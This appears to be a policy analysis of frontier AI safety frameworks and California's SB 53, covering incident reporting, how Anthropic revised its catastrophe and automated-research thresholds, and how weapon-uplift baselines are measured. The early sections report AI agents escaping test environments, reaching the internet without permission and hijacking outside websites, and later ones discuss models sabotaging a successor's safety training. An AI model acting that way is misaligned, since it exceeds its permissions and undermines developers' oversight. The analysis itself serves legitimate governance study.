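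Deaths and financial losses are a poor measure of how much officials can learn from an event. If the same agents had been looking for money instead of puzzle answers, they might have caused far greater losses with the same abilities. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that people would probably call the same intrusion "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" if a foreign state had carried it out, a judgement that does not depend on Hugging Face's losses.

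The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that legislators had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

The usual objection to a lower bar is that regulators would receive too many minor reports. The Office of Emergency Services made a version of this argument when it told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This is a real problem, because OpenAI found that agents probed the limits of their environments increasingly often during one training run. A duty to report every such attempt could produce thousands of reports from a single model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent, and they list how to sort reports among the decisions California has to make early.

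But this argument only works against a very low reporting threshold. In November the governor's office counted "dozens" of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If an office cannot read a few dozen reports, it needs more staff. SB 53 also exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so companies have less to fear from reporting than they might think.

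Aviation regulators deal with this problem by listing the types of event that must be reported. In the United States, an aircraft operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if no one is hurt. California could likewise require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission or takes control of its developer's systems. It could exempt failed attempts.

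Another reply is that the public found out anyway. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. But voluntary disclosure has gaps. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a May incident the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

A better definition might also have helped inside OpenAI. One team saw an agent reach the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the law's definition had listed unauthorised internet access by a model, that team would have had a reason to ask OpenAI's lawyers about it then. Even a lower threshold could not have guaranteed a report, since a company can only report what its staff recognise as an incident.

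## Anthropic's changing definitions of catastrophe and automated research

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026, far more often than OpenAI revised its own. Over that period, Anthropic removed the numbers from its definition of catastrophe and added several to its threshold for automated AI research.

### Catastrophe in its "plain meaning"

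In 2023 Anthropic defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model "directly caused" and that would not have happened without it. The amounts are close to OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Anthropic's causal test is much stricter than California's, which only requires a model to "materially contribute" to the harm.

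Taken literally, the test leaves out the case that most worried Anthropic at the time. If a terrorist uses a model to make a biological weapon, the terrorist causes the deaths and the model only helps. The test also excludes harm that would have happened without the model. If a poisoner gets a recipe from Anthropic's model, but a rival's model would have given her the same one, the deaths fall outside the definition. They would also fall outside it if she had used the rival's model instead. Such cases become more common as more companies build models of similar strength.

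The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh criticised this way of measuring catastrophe in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), which describes six measurement problems in company policies. Deaths and financial losses are easiest to count when one event does all the damage. They are poor measures of harm that builds up slowly or results from many people's actions. If hospitals in ten countries install software that a model wrote, and a flaw in it contributes to 3,000 deaths over five years, investigators may never agree on how many of those deaths the model caused, let alone caused directly.

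Anthropic's current wording avoids these problems. In a footnote to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the gravest harms that advanced AI could do, such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term in its "plain meaning" and deals with statutory definitions, such as SB 53's, in separate compliance documents. The same footnote appeared in version 3.0 in February 2026.

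The new wording fits the dangers Anthropic now worries about. One of the company's thresholds concerns AI systems that could sabotage their developer's work and thereby make a later global catastrophe more likely. A model that secretly spoils its successor's safety training doesn't directly kill anyone, so the 2023 causal test would probably have excluded it. The new wording can also cover a coup in a powerful country, which might involve few deaths and little damage.

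The cost is that outsiders can no longer tell where catastrophe begins. Most people would call a chemical attack that killed 3,000 people a catastrophe, and the 2023 figures would have covered it. But such an attack does not threaten human survival and might not destabilise any global system. Anthropic therefore claims the plain meaning of the word and then describes a narrower one. (Elsewhere in the policy it compares the harm from novel weapons with that of COVID-19, which killed millions.)

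In Anthropic's policy, capability thresholds trigger most duties, so this vagueness does less damage than it would if the word triggered them directly, as it does in California. The word matters most in Anthropic's conclusions. When the company reports that catastrophic risk from its models is low, a reader cannot tell whether it has ruled out an attack with 3,000 victims or only something far worse. That could matter under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, because a statement that is true in Anthropic's sense of the word could be false under California's definition.

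Keeping the statutory terms in a separate document may also have a legal effect, as with OpenAI's two documents. If the compliance document is Anthropic's framework under SB 53, breaking a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy probably does not breach the act.

### Five wordings of the research threshold

Anthropic treats the automation of AI research as a danger in its own right. Research at several times the usual speed could produce every other dangerous capability before anyone had prepared for it. The company added a threshold for automated research in 2024 and has changed the wording four times.

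| Version | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two separate thresholds: AI that can fully automate entry-level AI research, and AI that can dramatically accelerate the scaling of models |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help |
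| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without AI's help |

Under version 3.4, there are two routes to the threshold:

1. Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
2. Anthropic observes or expects "dramatic acceleration". AI capabilities must improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power. A continuation of the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

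Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company's computing power grows 3-fold in a year and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together amount to 9-fold progress. Because progress compounds, doubling that rate would produce 81-fold progress (9 × 9) in a year, rather than 18-fold.

Now suppose that progress without AI's help would have slowed to 3-fold a year, perhaps because of a chip shortage, and that AI research tools restore it to 9-fold. At 3-fold a year, 9-fold progress takes two years, so AI has doubled the rate. This would have met the definition in version 3.1, which compared progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect without AI. It doesn't meet the definition in version 3.4, which requires 81-fold progress in a year because Anthropic has already seen 9-fold a year without AI. At 3-fold a year, 81-fold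 progress takes four years, so AI would have to quadruple the rate.

The table below compares the wordings, assuming that 9-fold was both the average and the fastest rate before AI began to help and that the other conditions hold.

| Yearly progress without AI | Yearly progress with AI | Meets 3.0? | Meets 3.1? | Meets 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 81-fold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | No | Yes | No |
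| 27-fold | 81-fold | Arguably | No | No |

In the last row, the company has bought enough chips to reach 27-fold progress without AI's help. AI's help raises that to 81-fold, which is two years of progress at the old rate. Anthropic used that old rate as its fixed baseline in version 3.0. From version 3.1 on, the company would need 27 × 27, or 729-fold, progress. That change seems right, because chips account for most of the progress in this case.

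### Faster progress and faster researchers

The February wording had another ambiguity, which readers pointed out to Anthropic. Compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling what each researcher gets done. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the rate at which AI improves.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the two readings are far apart. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still triples each year, 81-fold progress requires algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so adding research labour alone brings diminishing returns. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much labour.

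Cotra herself estimates the initial labour boost at between 4 and 9 times, and she thinks keeping up the faster pace may now take a boost of about 10 times, since the easy discoveries are made first. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models. Such reports are weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own speed. But if the reports are even roughly right, Anthropic would have passed a test of doubled productivity some time ago.

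Anthropic said on its website that neither of its April changes significantly altered the substance of the policy, but acknowledged in the policy's changelog that the new threshold involved "some substantive changes to make it better reflect our underlying intent". Outsiders have no way to check what that intent was in February.

### Testing the reason for the July change

In the same changelog, Anthropic says it made the version 3.4 change because it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace. The company argues that if AI only makes up for a slowdown that has other causes, the overall trend might well continue at the same pace.

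That is possible, but only if the slowdown gets worse. If progress without AI stays at 3-fold a year, and AI doubles that rate in the first year, triples it in the second and quadruples it in the third, overall progress goes from 9-fold to 27-fold to 81-fold. The observed rate passes the test only in the third year, although the process Anthropic wants to detect was under way in the first. The words "or expect" reduce this problem because Anthropic could act in the first year on a forecast for the third, but the threshold would then be only as reliable as the forecast.

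The July wording also suits some of the threshold's purposes better than others. Once the threshold applies, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for misconduct by people and AI systems. In its recommendations for the industry, it warns that AI systems might by then do "much of the research and analysis that underpins risk assessment". The need for these precautions depends on how much of the work AI does. In the slowdown example, removing the AI tools would halve the rate of progress, so the company already relies on them heavily and has good reason to watch them closely, whether the total is 9-fold or 81-fold.

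The substitution route does not fill this gap, because it requires models that could replace every researcher and engineer. Anthropic concedes that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible. A threshold based on AI's share of the work would be a natural candidate.

Another difficulty is that the threshold can rise, because Anthropic itself judges what the fastest rate "without significant AI contributions" has been. If progress sped up from 9-fold to 27-fold for three generations of models and Anthropic attributed this to more chips and staff, 27-fold would become the new baseline and the threshold would rise from 81-fold to 729-fold. If it attributed the speed-up to AI, the threshold would stay at 81-fold.

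### What depends on the threshold

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model crosses the automated research threshold. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and at least one external reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers, but each section must go to at least one of them with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic may restrict what the reviewers publish only to protect confidential information.

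Reviews that Anthropic arranges voluntarily need not meet this standard. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to block publication of their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also demand an outside review.

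The label also matters for Anthropic's promises to delay its own work. There are two situations in which it commits to a delay:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

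Both commitments would lapse if even one rival had a highly capable model and weak safeguards, because Anthropic would no longer be alone in the lead and not every competitor would be careful. This is also when another careless developer would do the most harm. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to the company.

This is a large change from 2025. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, whether or not competitors did the same. Anthropic now argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

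### From "difficult to rule out" to crossed

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the older threshold for entry-level research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain the main ways a misaligned model could do harm and how it had dealt with them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold.

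Anthropic's first Risk Report came out the same month. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the report's section on automated research. One assessed the report as METR first received it, and the other accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered its models as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. According to a news story on Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and found that its models did not meet the threshold. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to the company's products, and AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less confident in this finding than before, because its models had begun to reach the top scores on its most concrete tests.

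METR then examined the evidence, with access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it "plausible that they had crossed" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, but that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

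If baseline progress is 9-fold a year, an acceleration of 1.97 times means 76-fold progress in a year, while the threshold requires 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for that difference to be meaningful. In its wider study of the company in October, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With the same baseline, that range corresponds to between 17-fold and 729-fold progress in a year.

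Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. She concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, since the pace had about doubled and METR thought AI was now the main reason. She and her more cautious colleagues were applying the same text, so they disagreed mostly about what the evidence showed. More evidence might settle the disagreement, but much of what exists is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a fair concern about this subject in particular, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the result.

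In early November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

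The combination creates a problem, though, because the policy's rule on compulsory outside review applies when a *model* crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed it only by expectation, its next Risk Report might cover no highly capable model, in which case the rule would not apply. Anthropic's separate plan for what it will do after crossing the threshold does include outside review, so skipping one would be hard to justify. The first of the commitments to delay also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so that commitment could apply immediately if the company had a clear lead. In November Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

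### Do the thresholds move as models approach them?

The timing of Anthropic's revisions is grounds for suspicion. In 2024 it demoted its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, after deciding that these abilities did not require stronger safeguards after all. In May 2025 it narrowed the list of insiders its next security standard had to guard against, eight days before putting that standard into effect. It dropped the entry-level research threshold two weeks after admitting that it was hard to rule out that a model had reached it. It then tightened the acceleration test one week before the date on which it assessed its models against that test.

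Anthropic replies that the early definitions were poor. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned "a great deal" about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of use. The drafting history partly supports this. The February 2026 wording was ambiguous, and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Also, not every change made the threshold harder to reach. In the slowdown example, version 3.1 made it easier, and version 3.4 reversed that.

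The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it declared the threshold crossed in November under its latest wording, when METR's researchers were still divided about July. A company that only wanted to avoid its thresholds could have rewritten this one again, or waited for a model that plainly met it. Anthropic may have had other motives, since a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides a serious risk from investors. Even so, the July wording did not keep the threshold out of reach for long.

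Anthropic's withdrawal of the entry-level threshold is harder to judge. The threshold's main safeguard survived, and the new policy requires more in that respect, because Anthropic now discusses the risk of sabotage in every Risk Report, whether or not a model can do the work of a junior researcher. But the old threshold gave outsiders a fairly clear question to ask the company, and Anthropic withdrew it just as the answer was becoming uncomfortable.

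The charge is more convincing when applied to what Anthropic must do once a model crosses a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic needed adequate safeguards before it could train or deploy such a model, whatever other companies did. In 2026, it may have to delay a highly capable model only if its competitors are far behind or all of them are careful. Improving the definition of automated research did not require this change. Anthropic justifies it by its competitors' behaviour, and that argument has to be judged separately.

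*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, accepts that argument with reservations. It says that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, but warns that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic does deserve credit for honesty here, because it announced the weaker commitment as a change, while OpenAI presented its condition about autonomy as what its policy had always meant.

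Revising a concept is normal in science, and Carnap would have accepted replacing a definition that had stopped being useful. But when a company redefines a threshold, it may release itself from a duty to other people, which astronomers did not do when they redefined "planet". It therefore needs to show more than that the new wording is better. It could apply both the old and new wordings for a year and publish both results, which would show whether the revision had changed the answer for any model it was about to release.

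## How much extra help counts as dangerous

Anthropic's research threshold compares AI progress with the pace the company would expect without AI's help. The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons similarly measure a model's uplift against a baseline, which is what its user could do without it. To apply such a threshold, a developer has to know whom the model might help, what else that person could have used, and how much extra help is too much. Policies usually describe the person fairly clearly, but they differ on the alternatives, and most express the amount of extra help with one vague word.

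### Rival baselines

OpenAI's High threshold covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this assistance against what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

Anthropic has two weapons thresholds. The lower one covers known kinds of weapon. A model meets it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. Anthropic gives no baseline for this threshold. For the upper one, which covers new kinds of weapon, a footnote gives an example baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Under that baseline, Anthropic would not count help that those models could already give as uplift, but OpenAI would.

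Google DeepMind refers to harm more directly. A model meets its September 2025 threshold, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels for risks that are significant but not severe. When the company decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards.

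Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by an industry body to which Meta and the other large American developers belong, explains that Meta looked for "net new" outcomes. Nobody could achieve these outcomes with existing tools, including other frontier models. OpenAI also uses a "net new" criterion but leaves other frontier models out of the comparison. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, both can therefore pose a "net new" risk under OpenAI's criterion, while neither can under Meta's.

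| Developer or law | What the model is compared with | Does the baseline move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level | Tools of 2021 | No |
| Anthropic, new kinds of weapon | Best AI models of 2023, as an example | No |
| Anthropic, known kinds of weapon | Not stated | Unclear |
| California | Information from sources other than a foundation model | Yes, as public information grows |
| Amazon | Other public research and tools | Yes |
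| Microsoft | Current tools, including models anyone can download | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, when accepting remaining risk | Other public models | Yes |
| Meta, 2025 | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Yes |

### Five small steps

Suppose the yearly chance of a successful biological attack is 1% before any AI model can help. Five developers then each release a model, one after another, and each model adds 0.4 percentage points to that chance. All five have promised strong safeguards for any model that adds a full percentage point.

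| Model | Yearly chance of an attack | Added since the previous model | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Second | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Third | 2.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Fifth | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

The third, fourth and fifth models need safeguards if the baseline is fixed, but not if it moves up after each release, even though the chance of an attack has tripled. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

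The problem gets worse if developers measure each increase as a percentage of the existing risk. The first model raises the risk by 40%, but the fifth raises it by only about 15%, because the risk is already higher by then. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring the increase in absolute terms for a related reason. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

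There is still a serious argument for a moving baseline. A sixth model, weaker than the fifth, could easily cross the fixed threshold. But if anyone can already download the fifth, safeguards on the sixth would protect nobody, because an attacker would use the stronger model. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others carry on, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

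This argument works well for a single release but poorly as a rule for every company. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. They also point out that for many AI risks it is unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether to include the company's own or only its competitors'. A developer that counts its own systems could use its previous release to justify its next one.

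OpenAI uses the fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model without comparable ones. According to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. This seems better than moving the threshold itself, because the model still counts as dangerous and the company has to explain its decision publicly. Safeguards can still weaken gradually, since being slightly more protective than a careless competitor may not require much.

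California's exclusion for public information avoids part of the problem in another way, because a developer cannot point to a rival's model as the alternative source. The baseline still rises as people publish more.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses a moving baseline. Reflection gave novices either its own unreleased model or another company's model, Kimi K3, without telling them which, and asked them to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with no laboratory work. The sample was small and one result was an outlier, so Reflection concluded only that neither model gives novices material uplift. But a comparison between two models cannot establish that on its own, because the two groups would have done equally well if both models had doubled the novices' chances of success.

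### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

A developer could avoid words like "significantly" by first setting a limit on risk. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk thresholds concern the harm itself, while a capability is only a rough sign of it. A developer can also apply the same limit to weapons and cyberattacks, so that it doesn't guard against one far more strictly than the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the developer to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

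Koessler and colleagues object to basing decisions directly on risk thresholds, mainly because nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A risk threshold also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on those.

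Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks per year, the chance that each succeeds and the harm done by a successful one. As an invented example, suppose a government will accept one extra expected death a year from novices using AI to attempt biological attacks. Its analysts expect 10 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths from each successful one. AI could then raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by at most 1 in 10,000 without exceeding that limit, because 10 × 1/10,000 × 1,000 = 1.

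A developer needs to translate that figure into something it can test. A novice has to produce a workable plan and then carry it out. Suppose that without AI, 10% of novices produce a workable plan and 1 in 1,000 of those carry it out, so 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The limit allows success to rise to 2 in 10,000. If the model helps only with planning, the share of novices with a workable plan can rise from 10% to 20% without exceeding the limit. The model therefore crosses the capability threshold if it more than doubles that share, which the developer can test without anyone carrying out a plan.

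How much extra help counts as dangerous depends on numbers nobody has measured. If there are 100 attempts a year instead of 10, the share with a workable plan can rise only to 11% before the help counts as dangerous. The limit is the same if 1 planner in 100 can carry out the plan. AI could plausibly cause either change by encouraging more people to try or by helping with the practical work.

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply this method to biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical estimate. Analysts can check estimates for cyberattacks against breach reports, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that the number of attempts, the chance of success and the death toll are all expert guesses, with no record to check them against.

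Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

The derivation is still useful because people can use it to find where they disagree. A critic who thinks doubling is too lax can argue that the analysts underestimated the number of attempts, whereas someone who objects to "significantly help" has no such number to dispute.

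### What trials with novices have found

Researchers can measure one part of the chain directly by giving some novices AI and others only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with or without AI for eight weeks. The participants attempted five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters turned off.

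Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

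The trial does not rule out uplift from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different answer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their 57 novices worked at computers on difficult biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest ones. With AI they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

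The two findings are compatible. A novice can ask a model for the answer to a written question, but still has to learn to handle living cells. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of this research, warns against comparing uplift estimates from studies with such different designs and recommends separate estimates for different kinds of user. A state programme may gain little relative to what it can already do, but a small gain could matter more there because the programme has the staff and equipment to use it. A threshold written only for novices would not account for this difference.

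### One result, several verdicts

Suppose a developer builds a new model exactly as helpful as those Zhang and colleagues tested, and accepts their written problems as a fair substitute for the real task. Compared with the internet alone, which is close to the tools of 2021, the model makes novices about four times as accurate. That improvement is surely "meaningful", so under OpenAI's wording the developer has good reason to treat the model as High. Under Meta's 2025 test, however, the same model enables nothing new, because equally good models are already public.

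The policies divide differently over the laboratory trial. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic decided in advance to use twice the baseline score as the mark in its own uplift trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97 times. The laboratory trial's best estimate of 1.4 times would fall well short of that mark, but its plausible range extends to 2.62, so a company could not rule out a doubling. The verdict here depends more on whether a company goes by the best estimate or has to rule out a doubling than on the exact number it chooses.

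OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the more cautious standard. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower weapons threshold. Later that year, OpenAI provisionally treated GPT-5 as having reached its High level, while saying that it did "not have definitive evidence". In November 2025, Google DeepMind found that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached its threshold. The models' abilities may have differed, but Google DeepMind's threshold also required a model to add expected harm at severe scale, which is much harder to show than that a model helps a novice.

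### "Significantly", "meaningful" and "expert-level"

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collects complaints about such wording. The paper gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from OpenAI's 2023 framework that observers could reasonably disagree about. OpenAI has since named a baseline year and a type of user, but it kept the word "meaningful".

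The word leaves some cases unsettled. A model might help one novice in 50 a great deal and the other 49 not at all. The average improvement would be tiny, but one successful attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe. Or a model might save a chemistry graduate a year of work on a weapon she would have finished anyway. She would be no more likely to succeed, but the police would have a year less to find her.

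"Significantly" has an extra problem, because researchers also use it in a statistical sense. A trivial effect can be statistically significant in a large enough trial, and a large effect may not be statistically significant in a small one.

Amazon has gone furthest in replacing such words with tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 527 people with limited relevant training wrote plans, on paper only, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some worked without the model being tested, some used it from the start, and others wrote a plan without it and then used it to revise. Experts then scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

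Uplift counted as "material" only if the model improved a score by at least a tenth of the scale and the difference was statistically significant. Both conditions had to hold for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise. An unreleased Amazon model met them only for radiological weapons. After Amazon added safeguards and tested the model again, the uplift was below the threshold.

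The same researchers counted a model's instructions as "expert-level" if experts rated at least 10% of the sampled work as equal to the teaching of an experienced specialist with a doctorate. The share was 69% for chemical weapons, 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological, so the model passed in all four fields. With a pass mark of 25%, it would have failed for biological weapons. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models can now be expected to give expert-level instruction, and that this no longer distinguishes the dangerous cases.

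That matters for California, where help with a weapon counts towards a catastrophic risk only if it is "expert-level". If courts read the phrase as Amazon does, most leading models may already provide such help, and the exclusion for public information would be almost the only limit on what counts. Under Amazon's own policy, which requires material uplift, the same results caused concern in one field out of four.

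Numerical thresholds still require some judgement. In the laboratory trial's cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Under Amazon's two conditions, that 13.5-point gap would be large enough, but it narrowly misses statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 17 points and statistically significant, at least before any correction for testing several tasks. The outcome would depend on whether people who dropped out are counted, so a company needs to decide that before it sees the results.

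### Anthropic's wording taken literally

In April 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as teams with expert support and moderate resources, make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.7 from that month, which conceded that, taken "at face value", many models already gave significant help of this kind. Anthropic called this a "very literal reading" that did not match the risks its policy was about, and said it would probably revise the text. It also admitted that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower threshold.

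In May, Anthropic revised the upper threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

This concept is better in one respect, because biologists can use evidence to debate whether the team could have succeeded without the specialist, whereas debates about whether the help was "significant" are mostly about the word. The harm threshold is also lower, since a weapon now qualifies if its consequences would be comparable to those of COVID-19.

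But the new wording requires much more help. A model that cut such a team's work from five years to one, but still left it needing the specialist, would plausibly have met the old wording and does not meet the new one. Anthropic changed the text after deciding that models already met it literally, the same pattern that made its research threshold look suspicious. In its favour, Anthropic announced the problem before making the change and did not claim that the old wording had always meant the same as the new.

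### Why developers keep the vague words

Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because AI is developing too quickly. It prefers to require developers to make a strong argument for safety and let them decide how. It accepts that, as a result, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Google DeepMind similarly warns that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still immature.

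These are reasonable grounds for keeping exact numbers out of a policy meant to last for years. A pass mark based on today's written tests could become useless once every model gets full marks. Gupta and colleagues expect to recalibrate their own numbers as models improve. Writing about explication, Brun argued that making a concept more exact does not always improve it.

A company has less reason to leave the numbers out of its plan for a particular test. By the time a company recruits novices for a trial, it knows which model it is testing, what the control group may use and how experts will score the results. It can then publish a pass mark and say what it will do if the result is inconclusive. Otherwise, the people who want to release the model can define "meaningful" after seeing the score.

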